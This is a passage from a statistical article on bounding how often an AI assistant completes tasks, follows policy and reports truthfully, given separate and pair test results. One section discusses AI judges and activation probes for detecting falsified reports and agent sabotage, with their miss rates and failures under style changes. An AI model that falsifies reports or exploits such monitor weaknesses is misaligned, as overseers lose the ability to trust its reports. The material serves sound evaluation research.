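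The last two conditions are linear, despite looking like products, because a and b are known numbers. Independence between errors is harder to include. Finkelstein and colleagues note that independence assumptions generally lead to nonlinear conditions, but identify some useful exceptions.

The next table shows how errors widen the interval for "A and B and C" when all six tests have the same limit.

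| Largest share of wrong verdicts in each test | Interval for "A and B and C" | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.67, 0.72] | 0.05 |
| 1 per cent | [0.64, 0.73] | 0.09 |
| 2 per cent | [0.61, 0.74] | 0.13 |
| 3 per cent | [0.59, 0.75] | 0.16 |
| 5 per cent | [0.56, 0.77] | 0.21 |

Running more conversations would not shrink these widths, because it would show more precisely how often the judges pass the assistant but not how often they are wrong.

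The upper end rises by only the error limit because it depends on one pass rate, 0.72 for "B and C". The earlier certificate for the lower end, P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B), uses three rates, and all three could be wrong in the unfavourable direction. With 3 per cent errors it guarantees only 0.77 + 0.69 − 0.88 = 0.58. A different certificate now does slightly better. An episode with all three properties counts in all three pair rates, and any other episode counts in at most one, so the pair rates add up to at most 1 + 2t. Therefore

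t ≥ (0.77 + 0.69 + 0.72 − 1) / 2 = 0.59

This bound is attainable. An assistant could have A, B and C in 59 per cent of episodes, and lack only C in 18 per cent, only B in 13 per cent and only A in 10 per cent. If each pair test wrongly passes 3 per cent of episodes, the tests of B and C each wrongly fail 2 per cent, and the test of A makes no errors, then the six pass rates are exactly those in the example.

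The test errors have a larger effect on the bad cell, where the assistant completes the task but breaks the policy and misreports. Its upper limit is the rate for B minus the rate for "A and B", so it rises from 0.05 to 0.88 − 0.77 = 0.11. That is higher than the limit of 0.10 that error-free tests of the three separate properties would have given without any pair tests.

Knowing the direction of the errors helps. If all six tests sometimes miss a fault but never report one that isn't there, every mᵢ is 0. With up to 3 per cent wrong passes, the interval becomes [0.61, 0.72], with its upper end unchanged. If the tests can err both ways, with a sensitivity of at least 0.95 and a specificity of at least 0.90, the interval is about [0.59, 0.76].

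### Verdicts on pairs

The 3 per cent limit may be too low for the pair tests. Suppose an evaluator judges A and B separately in each episode and passes the pair if both verdicts are favourable. If each verdict is wrong in 3 per cent of episodes, and the errors fall in different episodes, the pair verdict can be wrong in as many as 6 per cent, which is the union bound applied to errors. The pair verdict is wrong less often if the two errors occur in the same episodes, or if an unfavourable verdict on B makes a mistake about A irrelevant.

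With an error limit of 6 per cent for the three pair tests and 3 per cent for the separate tests, the interval for "A and B and C" widens to [0.545, 0.78]. It is therefore most important to check for errors in the tests that narrowed the interval most when every verdict was assumed correct.

The specificity of a pair verdict also depends on which faults occur. One mistake can be enough to pass an assistant that lacks only A, while passing one that lacks both A and B takes two. When each verdict has a specificity of 0.90 and the errors are independent, the pair verdict catches 99 per cent of double faults but may catch only about 90 per cent of single ones. The evaluator can't work out the overall specificity without knowing how often the faults coincide, which is part of what the tests were meant to measure. It is safer to calibrate the pair verdict directly, on conversations where humans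 have judged the pair.

### Measured error rates of judges and activation probes

An error limit of 3 per cent is hard to meet. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 was wrong on 17.8 per cent of the responses, and the three human annotators were wrong on 14 to 16 per cent. If all six of the assistant's tests were as unreliable as GPT-4 was there, the interval would be [0.37, 0.90]. Newer judges may do much better on an easier question, such as whether the assistant checked the customer's identity, but the team has to measure their error rates.

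Lee and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven newer judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two responses is better. They asked whether a given number of human labels would be better used to correct a judge or to score the test items directly. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, direct human scoring gave the less variable estimate for all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost accurate enough to make correction the better use of the labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

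Evaluators can also test for truthful reporting with an activation probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *AgentDecept* (2026) applied one to GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model reread the work of Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, meaning that a randomly chosen positive example would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 98 per cent of the time. But with a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification, and with one that flagged 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

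When such a probe is used to test C, a pass means the probe raised no alarm. Its specificity is the share of false reports it catches, and its sensitivity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If the rates from *AgentDecept* held for whole episodes, an assistant that reports truthfully in 80 per cent of episodes would pass in about 87 per cent with the looser threshold and 95 per cent with the stricter one, which misses most of the false reports. This assumption is generous, because the probe can raise a false alarm on any turn of a long conversation. Using these error rates as limits, the intervals for the true rate would be [0.77, 0.89] and [0.76, 0.96] respectively.

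AI monitors that read transcripts aren't necessarily better than probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared the two on agents that sabotage their tasks, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1 per cent. After the sabotage began, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. On one large Qwen model, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

A probe may also measure something other than the intended property. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one family of probes detected that a model had deceptive instructions, whether or not it deceived anyone. If the assistant reports truthfully despite such instructions, it has C, but the probe would fail it.

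### How far a calibration carries over

Human-labelled samples often contain a higher share of failures than ordinary use does, because evaluators collect them to study mistakes. Whether this matters depends on which figure the team takes from the sample. Suppose half the calibration conversations have truthful reports, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are exactly 0.95 and 0.90. The judge then passes 52.5 per cent of the calibration conversations. Suppose also that it passes 80 per cent of the new conversations.

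| What the team carries over from the calibration sample | Estimated true rate in the new conversations |
|---|---|
| The sensitivity and specificity | 0.82 |
| The difference between the pass rate and the true rate (0.525 − 0.50) | 0.775 |
| The share of passed and of failed conversations with truthful reports | 0.73 |

Only the estimate from sensitivity and specificity is right. A pass is stronger evidence of a truthful report when most reports are truthful, so the shares in the last row change with the true rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true rate differed between the calibration and test data. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased, but the other methods, including the one behind prediction-powered inference, became biased.

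That result assumes the judge treats true and false reports the same way in both sets, and using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee this. Lee and colleagues mention that a response's length and style can influence verdicts. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained only on neutral examples failed after trivial changes in style. Training on four additional styles was enough for them to work on styles they hadn't seen. A calibration also misses any change in the assistant's behaviour when it recognises a test.

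A change in the mix of faults can change the judge's specificity even if its response to each kind of fault stays the same. Suppose the judge catches 98 per cent of blatant falsehoods and 60 per cent of subtle ones. If a fifth of the falsehoods in the calibration sample are subtle, the judge's specificity is about 0.90. If half of an updated assistant's falsehoods are subtle, the specificity falls to 0.79, and a minimum of 0.90 no longer holds.

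The team can protect itself by setting the minimum specificity to the lowest value for any kind of fault, which is 0.60, for subtle falsehoods. With the same minimum sensitivity of 0.95, the pass rate of 0.80 then gives a true rate between 0.67 and 0.84. That interval holds for any mixture of the two kinds, but not for a kind of falsehood that is even harder to catch and absent from the calibration sample.

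## Sampling error in the pass rates

Each of the six pass rates comes from 500 conversations, and another 500 would give slightly different rates. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p measured on n conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.013 for A and 0.020 for "B and C". These errors are large relative to the interval for all three properties, which is only 0.05 wide.

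Suppose that, by chance, the team records 410 passes instead of 400 for "A and B", and 420 instead of 425 for B. Neither shift is unusual, but together they raise the lower end of the interval to 0.82 + 0.72 − 0.84 = 0.70, so the programme returns [0.70, 0.72]. If the assistant actually does everything right in 68 per cent of episodes, the true value lies outside this interval.

These errors don't average out over repeated evaluations. The lower end is the largest of several sums of pass rates, and in the example two of those sums are tied at 0.67. The larger of two noisy estimates of the same number is too high on average, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of their difference, or about 0.014 here. Similarly, the upper end is the smallest of several sums, two of which are tied at 0.72, so it is too low by about 0.015 on average. The computed interval is therefore about 0.02 wide on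 average, even if the true rates leave a range of 0.05.

Chance can also leave the programme with no solution. The share of episodes with neither A nor C is 1 − 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.75 = 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03, so the observed share would be negative in 4 or 5 per cent of repetitions even though no test is faulty. The rates can be inconsistent in other ways too, and by the union bound the total risk of inconsistency is at most about 18 per cent.

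### Covering the interval or covering the true value

A confidence interval for a combined property can be designed to contain either the whole sharp interval or just the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that a confidence interval containing the whole sharp interval also contains the true value, because the true value lies inside the sharp interval. Containing just the true value is a weaker requirement, so it allows a shorter confidence interval.

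The earlier bounds from the tests of A and "A and B" put B between 0.80 and 0.90, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.022 for the two ends. To cover both ends, the team can move each outward by 1.96 standard errors, which gives [0.765, 0.944]. To cover only the true rate, the team can move each end by 1.645 standard errors, which gives [0.771, 0.937]. The smaller move is enough because the true rate can't be close to both ends at once. If it is near 0.90, an error at the lower end will almost never make the interval miss it, so the team can allow the full 5 per cent risk at the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end if the true rate is near 0.80.

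This reasoning breaks down when the sharp interval is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and the coverage falls towards 90 per cent. Imbens and Manski therefore replace 1.645 with a number c that solves

Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where w is the estimated width, s is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If w is 0, c is 1.96, and as w grows, c falls to 1.645. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on a hidden assumption, that the estimate of the width is exceptionally precise when the width is close to zero.

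The company is deciding about one assistant with one true rate, so the weaker guarantee would be enough. But these formulas need well-behaved estimates of the interval's two ends, and the ends of the assistant's interval are the largest and smallest of several noisy sums. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) offers a method that still returns an interval when the estimated ends cross, but warns that its assumption is unlikely to hold for bounds of this kind. Methods designed for a single unknown value can fall far short of their nominal coverage. In one simulation in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), a method of this type with 90 per cent nominal coverage covered the whole interval only about 66 per cent of the time.

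### The confidence box

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid estimating the ends directly. They put a confidence interval around each pass rate and let the programme choose any rates inside those intervals. The set of intervals is the confidence box. For six tests and 95 per cent joint confidence, the procedure is:

1. Divide the 5 per cent error allowance by six, so that each interval may miss its true rate with probability 0.0083, half of it on each side.
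2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each test. For 450 passes in 500, the lower limit is the rate at which 450 or more passes would have a probability of only 0.0042. The upper limit is the rate at which 450 or fewer would.
3. Replace each equation in Hailperin's programme with two inequalities, one for each limit.
4. Minimise and maximise the probability of the combined property. The minimum is the certified floor.

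Each interval misses its true rate with probability at most 0.05/6, so by the union bound the probability that any of the six misses is at most 0.05. If none misses, the assistant's true joint distribution satisfies every inequality and is one of the candidates in the programme. The true value of the combined property then lies between the minimum and maximum over all candidates.

This argument holds however A, B and C are related. The six samples can depend on each other, because the union bound doesn't require independence. But each test needs a sample of independent episodes from the common set of requests, because the Clopper–Pearson limits assume it.

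When the box contains the true rates, every joint distribution with those rates is a candidate, so the result contains the whole sharp interval, not just the one true value. This holds for every combined property at the same time, so the company can also ask about the bad cell, or about any two of the three properties, without using more of the allowance.

### The assistant with 500 episodes per test

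With samples this large, the Clopper–Pearson limits are close to the pass rate plus or minus 2.64 standard errors. This normal approximation gives the following box.

| Test | Pass rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.865 | 0.935 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.808 | 0.892 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| B and C | 0.72 | 0.667 | 0.773 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.699 | 0.801 |

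The upper end for "A and B and C" is the upper limit for "B and C", 0.77. For the lower end, the certificate used with exact rates, P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B), now guarantees only 0.753 + 0.667 − 0.892 = 0.53. The certificate that worked best with test errors is again better:

t ≥ (P(A and B) + P(B and C) + P(A and C) − 1) / 2 = (0.753 + 0.667 + 0.699 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.56

Sampling error affects the pairwise certificate less because that certificate halves the error in each rate, while the other includes three errors in full. The floor is attainable. An assistant with all three properties in 56 per cent of episodes and exactly two in the rest can match the three lower limits for the pairs, and its separate rates fall inside the box. Exact Clopper–Pearson limits would lower the floor by about half a percentage point.

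| What the interval allows for | A and B and C | B without A and without C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (six exact rates) | [0.67, 0.72] | [0, 0.05] |
| Sampling error | [0.56, 0.77] | [0, 0.14] |
| Sampling error, and wrong verdicts in up to 3 per cent of episodes per test | [0.51, 0.80] | [0, 0.17] |
| Nothing (three exact separate rates, no pair tests) | [0.55, 0.80] | [0, 0.10] |

The pair tests no longer help bound the bad cell. Its earlier upper limit, the rate for B minus the rate for "A and B", can now be as high as 0.139. The test of A alone gives a slightly lower limit, because the assistant can't break the policy in more than 1 − 0.865 = 0.135 of episodes.

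In the third row, a test's true rate can lie up to 0.03 outside its confidence interval. In that case, six tests on 3,000 conversations bound the rate of "A and B and C" no more tightly than three exactly known separate rates would.

The box also helps the team judge whether chance could explain a contradiction between test results. A rate of 0.60 for "B and C" made the exact programme unsolvable, but with 500 episodes per test, the box for those figures still contains consistent rates, so chance could explain the conflict. If the box contains no consistent rates, chance is a poor explanation, because that happens in at most 5 per cent of evaluations where all the assumptions hold.

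### When another test raises or lowers the floor

The third pair test added nothing when the rates were exact, but it helps when they are uncertain. If the team leaves out the test of "A and C" but still divides the allowance by six, the best remaining certificate is P(B and C) + P(A) − 1, which gives a floor of 0.667 + 0.865 − 1 ≈ 0.53. Including the third pair test raises the floor to 0.56.

But a new test can also lower the floor. Suppose the team adds four tests about politeness, one for politeness alone and one for its combination with each of A, B and C, and the results have no bearing on how A, B and C occur together. Ten rates now share the allowance, so each interval extends 2.81 standard errors instead of 2.64. The floor for "A and B and C" falls slightly, from 0.559 to 0.555, even though the team has run 2,000 more conversations.

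Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this with a fixed allowance. They list every test they might run and divide the 5 per cent by the number of listed tests from the start, whichever ones they eventually use. A new test then adds inequalities without loosening the old ones, so the floor can't fall. However, the floor is slightly lower while some of the listed tests are missing. In their data on four agents, reserving the allowance for fourteen rates and using only ten lowered the floor by about one percentage point.

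The allowance doesn't have to be split equally. A team that only needs a floor could use all of it on the lower limits of the three pair rates, which would give 0.57. The team has to choose the split before it sees the results, because picking the most favorable one afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

### Less conservative methods

The box is cautious partly because its worst case puts all three pair rates at their lower limits at once. Three independent samples are rarely that unlucky together. If the team chooses a single certificate in advance, it can let the errors partly cancel. The standard error of P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B) is

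√(0.018² + 0.020² + 0.016²) ≈ 0.031

so a one-sided 95 per cent lower limit for "A and B and C" is 0.67 − 1.645 × 0.031 ≈ 0.62. This is well above the 0.57 from the one-sided box. A poor choice of certificate costs only precision, but choosing after seeing the results would bring back the upward bias of picking the largest sum. A team that wants to keep three candidates open can give each a third of the allowance, and the limit in this example is then 0.60.

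Recording more from the same episodes helps too. If the team keeps the separate verdicts on A and B from their pair test, it can count directly how often the assistant shows B but not A. At 25 conversations in 500, that rate is at most 0.076 after adding 2.64 standard errors, or about 0.08 with exact limits, which matter more for rare outcomes. When the two rates came from separate samples, the difference between them could be as large as 0.139. Two results improve:

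- The upper limit for the bad cell falls from 0.14 to about 0.08.
- The floor for "A and B and C" rises to about 0.59, because t is at least P(B and C) − P(B and not A).

If the team keeps the box, using the independence of the six samples barely narrows the intervals. An exact calculation for independent intervals would reduce each half-width from 2.638 standard errors to 2.631.

Econometricians have developed more general methods for linear programmes with estimated inputs. Fang, Shaikh and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients*, test whether a system of linear equations has a solution with no negative unknowns when the right-hand sides are estimates. To get a confidence interval for "A and B and C", the team would test one possible value at a time:

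1. Add the equation "cell 1 = γ" to the programme, where γ is the value under test.
2. Measure how badly the observed rates violate the conditions for a solution, relative to their standard errors. A linear programme finds the largest violation.
3. Estimate how large a violation chance alone would produce. This step uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples from the existing data and solves one linear programme for each. Conditions that the data satisfy with plenty of room have little influence.
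4. Reject γ if the observed violation is larger than chance would produce in 95 per cent of samples.

The remaining values of γ form the interval. The method uses the data to determine which conditions matter, whereas the box allows for every combination of errors. The method also works on large problems, such as a health insurance study with 253 equations and 15,000 unknowns. Fang and colleagues provide an R package for it.

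Its guarantee is weaker in that it holds only as the samples grow. The theory requires the square of the number of equations to be small relative to the sample size, and for the assistant these are 64 and 500. It also assumes a single sample of independent observations, so the team would have to adapt the bootstrap to six separate samples. Resampling the conversations and solving the original programme each time would be simpler but isn't safe. Fang and colleagues point out that a well-known study of broadband demand, which also forced its estimates to be valid probabilities, used a bootstrap that fails even in large samples.

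The box is probably the better default when a decision depends on a guarantee, because its proof holds for any sample size and anyone can check it. A certificate chosen in advance is a good alternative when the team knows which combined property it needs.

### Repeated runs of the same request

All of these methods need care when the episodes aren't independent. Suppose each test's 500 conversations are five runs on each of 100 requests. The assistant may fail all five runs on a difficult request, so the last four add little information about other requests.

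Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same request. With five runs per request and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 500 conversations give about as much information as 167 independent ones. The interval for "A and B and C" then widens from [0.56, 0.77] to about [0.50, 0.81]. If runs on the same request always agree, the 500 conversations give only as much information as 100 independent ones. With a fixed budget of 500 conversations, the team should therefore run 500 different requests once each.

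Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for a related problem, dependence between missions that ran close together in time. The largest design effect they measured was 1.15. When they assumed a design effect of 1.5 and kept the observed proportions fixed, their floors fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. Each mission in their data was a separate draw, so these figures don't show how much repeated runs of one task would matter.

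### Looking at the results more than once

The 95 per cent guarantee holds only if a team fixes the sample size beforehand. If the team instead checks the floor after every 100 conversations and stops as soon as it exceeds a target, each check adds another chance that sampling error will push the floor too high.

If the number of looks is known, the allowance can cover all of them. Five looks at six rates make 30 intervals, each extending 3.14 standard errors. The option of stopping early lowers the floor only slightly, from about 0.56 to about 0.54 at the last look, with 500 conversations per test.

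Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting test when the number of looks is unlimited. To show that a success rate is above some value p₀, the test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. With p₀ = 0.80 and λ = 0.625, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. If the true rate is at most 0.80, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the team can look after every episode and stop whenever it likes. In simulations at a true rate of 0.80, with six bet sizes and 8,000 runs of 500 episodes for each size, the wealth reached 20 in at most 4.7 per cent of runs.

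A confidence box can use the same idea. For each rate, the values that the bets haven't yet ruled out form an interval that is valid at every look. The six rates have two limits each, so the bets rule out a value only when the wealth against it reaches 12 × 20 = 240.

Repeated runs are still a problem with betting. The test assumes that the chance of a pass stays at or below p₀ whatever the earlier results. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme case where a single coin toss decides every episode, so they all pass or all fail. The success rate is 0.5, but a test of p₀ = 0.5 with λ = 1 reaches 20 after eight passes, so half the time it wrongly certifies a rate above 0.5. Five consecutive runs of one request have a milder form of the same problem, so each bet should be on a new request.

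### Error rates from a calibration sample

The 3 per cent limit on wrong verdicts was an assumption. If it comes from a human-labelled sample, it has sampling error too. Even if the labels reveal no wrong verdicts, the team needs 99 episodes to bring the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate below 3 per cent. To establish the limit for all six tests together, it needs 158 episodes per test with no wrong verdicts, and this uses the entire 5 per cent allowance and leaves none for the pass rates.

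Chen and colleagues likewise say that the minimum sensitivity and specificity in their bounds should be lower confidence limits, not estimates. Suppose humans label 100 true and 100 false reports, and the judge of C passes 95 of the true ones and fails 90 of the false ones. Dividing a 5 per cent allowance for error equally among four limits (two for the pass rate, one for sensitivity and one for specificity) gives a sensitivity of at least 0.88 and a specificity of at least 0.81. With 400 passes in 500 conversations, the true rate for C is then between about 0.70 and 0.96. Treating 0.95, 0.90 and the pass rate as exact gave a range of 0.78 to 0.84.

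The upper limit is affected most, because it is the pass rate divided by the sensitivity. More test conversations would help only a little, and the team would gain more by labeling more reports. If no true rate is consistent with both the accuracy limits and the pass rate, Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence against the accuracy limits.

### How many episodes a given width needs

Larger samples shrink the part of the interval that comes from sampling error, but a width of 0.05 remains however many episodes the team runs. The table assumes that the observed rates stay the same and that the tests make no errors.

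| Width of the interval for "A and B and C" | Episodes per test | Episodes in all six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 0.15 | 1,900 | 11,400 |
| 0.10 | 7,600 | 45,600 |
| 0.06 | 191,000 | 1,146,000 |
| 0.05 | not attainable | not attainable |

If the team doesn't yet know the pass rates, it can choose the number of episodes using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true rate. Running ln(2/α)/(2ε²) episodes is enough to estimate a rate to within ε with an error probability of at most α. To estimate all six rates to within 0.05 with joint confidence of 95 per cent, the team can set α to 0.05/6, which gives about 1,100 episodes per test.

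How the team divides a fixed number of conversations among the tests also matters. With exact rates, the separate tests raise the lower bound from 0.635 to 0.67. With only 3,000 conversations, it is better to skip the separate tests and run 1,000 conversations for each pair. The allowance is then split among only three rates, and each rate has a smaller standard error, which narrows the interval from [0.56, 0.77] to [0.59, 0.75].

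Where possible, judging all three properties in the same conversations takes far fewer conversations than either plan. If the assistant does everything right in about 70 per cent of them, about 320 conversations give a 95 per cent interval 0.10 wide, compared with 45,600 for the six separate tests.

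## Multiplying, bounding or fitting a model: what experiments on AI systems show

A team with only separate and pair results can estimate a combined property in three ways. It can multiply the pass rates, bound the answer with a linear programme, or fit a model of how the properties depend on one another. The fourth way is to go back and score every property in the same episodes. For the account assistant, taking the six pass rates as exact, the methods give:

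| Method | All three properties hold | None of the three holds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate rates | 0.612 | 0.003 |
| Bound with all six rates | [0.67, 0.72] | [0, 0.05] |
| Fit a model to all six rates | 0.687 | 0.033 |
| Score all three in the same episodes | direct count | direct count |

In addition to using the six rates, the model in the third row assumes that A and B are associated equally strongly whether or not the assistant shows C. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of B when A is present divided by the odds of B when A is absent. This assumption sets the free number t to 0.687 and gives an odds ratio of about 5.8, both with and without C. The six tests can't confirm or refute the assumption.

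### Which way multiplication errs

Suppose two properties have rates p and q, and hold together at a rate of pq + d. The number d is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to occur together. The rate at which both are absent is then

1 − p − q + (pq + d) = (1 − p)(1 − q) + d

so multiplication misses the same d in both cases. For A and B, d is 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035. Multiplying gives 0.765 instead of 0.80 for both present, which is about 4 per cent too low. For both absent it gives 0.015 instead of 0.05, less than a third of the right figure.

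The first error is cautious, because the assistant does better than the product suggests. The second is dangerous if one property is supposed to make up for the failure of another. For example, if the company relies on truthful reports to reveal policy breaches, it is exposed whenever A and C fail together. That happens in 5 per cent of test episodes, compared with the 2 per cent predicted by multiplication.

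With three or more properties, the product is too low for "all succeed" if each property is positively associated with the combination of those after it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this by splitting the gap into steps. For the assistant, it is

P(A and B and C) − 0.612 = Cov(A, "B and C") + 0.90 × Cov(B, C)

where Cov stands for covariance. The second covariance is 0.72 − 0.68 = 0.04. The first is t − 0.90 × 0.72, which is at least 0.022 because t is at least 0.67. Both are positive, so the product is too low.

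Positive association within every pair doesn't always determine whether the product is too high or too low. Each pair of the assistant's failures occurs together more often than independence predicts, but if t is 0.72, all three failures never occur together. The product of 0.003 for "none of the three" would then be slightly too high.

When A and B are negatively associated, the error goes the other way, and multiplying their rates overstates how often a model has both. This could happen if an assistant follows the access policy mainly by turning away difficult requests, so that it often has A when it lacks B.

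### Two agents on 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the size of the error in an experiment published in August 2026. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. Two agents worked in turn on each mission, which was a retail or financial task such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction. Fixed code decided whether each agent had met its requirements, so no AI judge could introduce shared errors.

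The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Gemma 3 12B from a different vendor, with 6,000 missions for each choice. All figures in the table are percentages of missions.

| Second agent | First failed | Second failed | Both failed | Both failed, by multiplying | Both succeeded | Both succeeded, by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
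| Same model | 39.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 14.6 | 59.7 | 38.1 |
| Same vendor | 39.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 19.9 | 48.1 | 29.9 |
| Different vendor | 37.9 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 14.0 | 58.3 | 39.2 |

In the first row, multiplying gives estimates that are about 22 percentage points too low for both outcomes. Both agents failed on 2,177 (90 per cent) of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed, so a second copy of the model would have been a poor backup for the first.

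Part of this association could be because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the association also appeared in two secondary experiments where the agents never saw each other's work, so this can't be the whole explanation.

One of the hypotheses Bhardwaj and colleagues registered failed. They expected the association between the agents' failures to be strongest when the agents used the same model, weaker with different models from the same vendor, and weakest with models from different vendors. Changing the model weakened the association in all three experiments, but changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. In the main experiment, the odds ratio was about 784 with the same model, 131 with different models from the same vendor, and 107 with different vendors. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

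A simpler measure gives the opposite result. Of the missions where at least one agent failed, both failed in 74 per cent when the models came from the same vendor and 79 per cent when they came from different vendors. Ministral 8B is the weaker model and failed alone on 757 missions, which lowers the percentage for its pair. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates, but Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise it only after seeing the results. The comparison between the same model and a different vendor also held on the measure they had registered.

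The main experiment used fairly small models that failed often. In a secondary experiment with 1,901 missions, Grok 4.5 worked first and failed on 1.7 per cent, and Mistral Small worked second and failed on 5.9 per cent. Both failed on 33 missions, or 1.7 per cent, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives 0.1 per cent. The error is small in percentage points, but the true rate of joint failure is about 17 times the product. In this experiment too, the first model handed its work to the second, and 33 joint failures is a small sample.

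The paper is a preprint, and its lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the software being evaluated. The authors released their analysis code, but they registered the hypotheses in their own repository, so no outside registry can confirm the date. The experiment also concerns different agents in a pipeline, while the account assistant is one model with several properties. It shows that multiplication can be badly wrong for AI systems, but we can infer little about A, B and C from the figure of 22 points.

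### Shared errors in other studies

Other researchers have found shared failures with different models and tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, but it suggests that their mistakes have common causes.

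Kim and colleagues also found that two models from the same company agreed in their errors more often than models from different companies. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, the difference was about 2 percentage points on that set of questions and about 7 points on a second set with 349 models. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation between errors of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. So the vendor probably matters a little. Bhardwaj and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, because they tried only one substitute model of each kind.

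Choosing models from different vendors doesn't make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Software engineers met the problem much earlier, when they tried to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For code written by language models, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that majority voting gave less than half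 the improvement expected under independence. Programs from the same model were the most likely to fail together.

Voting can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three agent-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Multiplying failure rates would have correctly predicted a benefit but misjudged its size.

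### Several requirements on one model

In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the closest evidence to the assistant's case, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave a model several instructions at once and used code to check the same output against each one. One benchmark consists of writing tasks with up to ten rules, such as including a keyword or avoiding a punctuation mark, and the other consists of programming tasks with up to six style rules. They then tried to predict how often a model would follow every rule. The table shows the average absolute error of these predictions over six models.

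| Prediction method | 5 writing rules | 10 writing rules | 3 code rules | 6 code rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply rates measured one rule at a time | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Multiply rates measured with all the rules present | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fitted model using only the number of rules | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fitted model using the number and kind of rules | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

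The second row is the best case for multiplication. Formatting rules probably fail for largely separate reasons, so independence is a fair approximation once the rates are right. But some of the agreement is trivial, because Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 almost never followed the indentation rule. If one rate is close to 0, the product and the true joint rate are both close to 0, regardless of how dependent the rules are. The product is useful mainly for combinations nobody has tried, because anyone who has checked all the rules in the same outputs can count the joint successes.

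The estimate in the first row was wrong mainly because the rates fell when more rules were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the line-length rule in 97 per cent of outputs when it was the only rule, but in 2 per cent when there were five others. Assuming independence did not cause that drop, and a linear programme using the 97 per cent figure would also have been wrong.

*SWE-IF* (2025) scored coding models on whether they followed all their instructions together, and most of the advanced models fell below 50 per cent with three or more instructions. It attributes the fall to multiplication, since even the best models were below 90 per cent on a single instruction. But if a model followed each of three instructions 90 per cent of the time, independently, it would follow all three 73 per cent of the time. Each rate would have to be below about 79 per cent for the product to fall under 50,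 so part of the explanation may again be that models follow each instruction less often when others are present.

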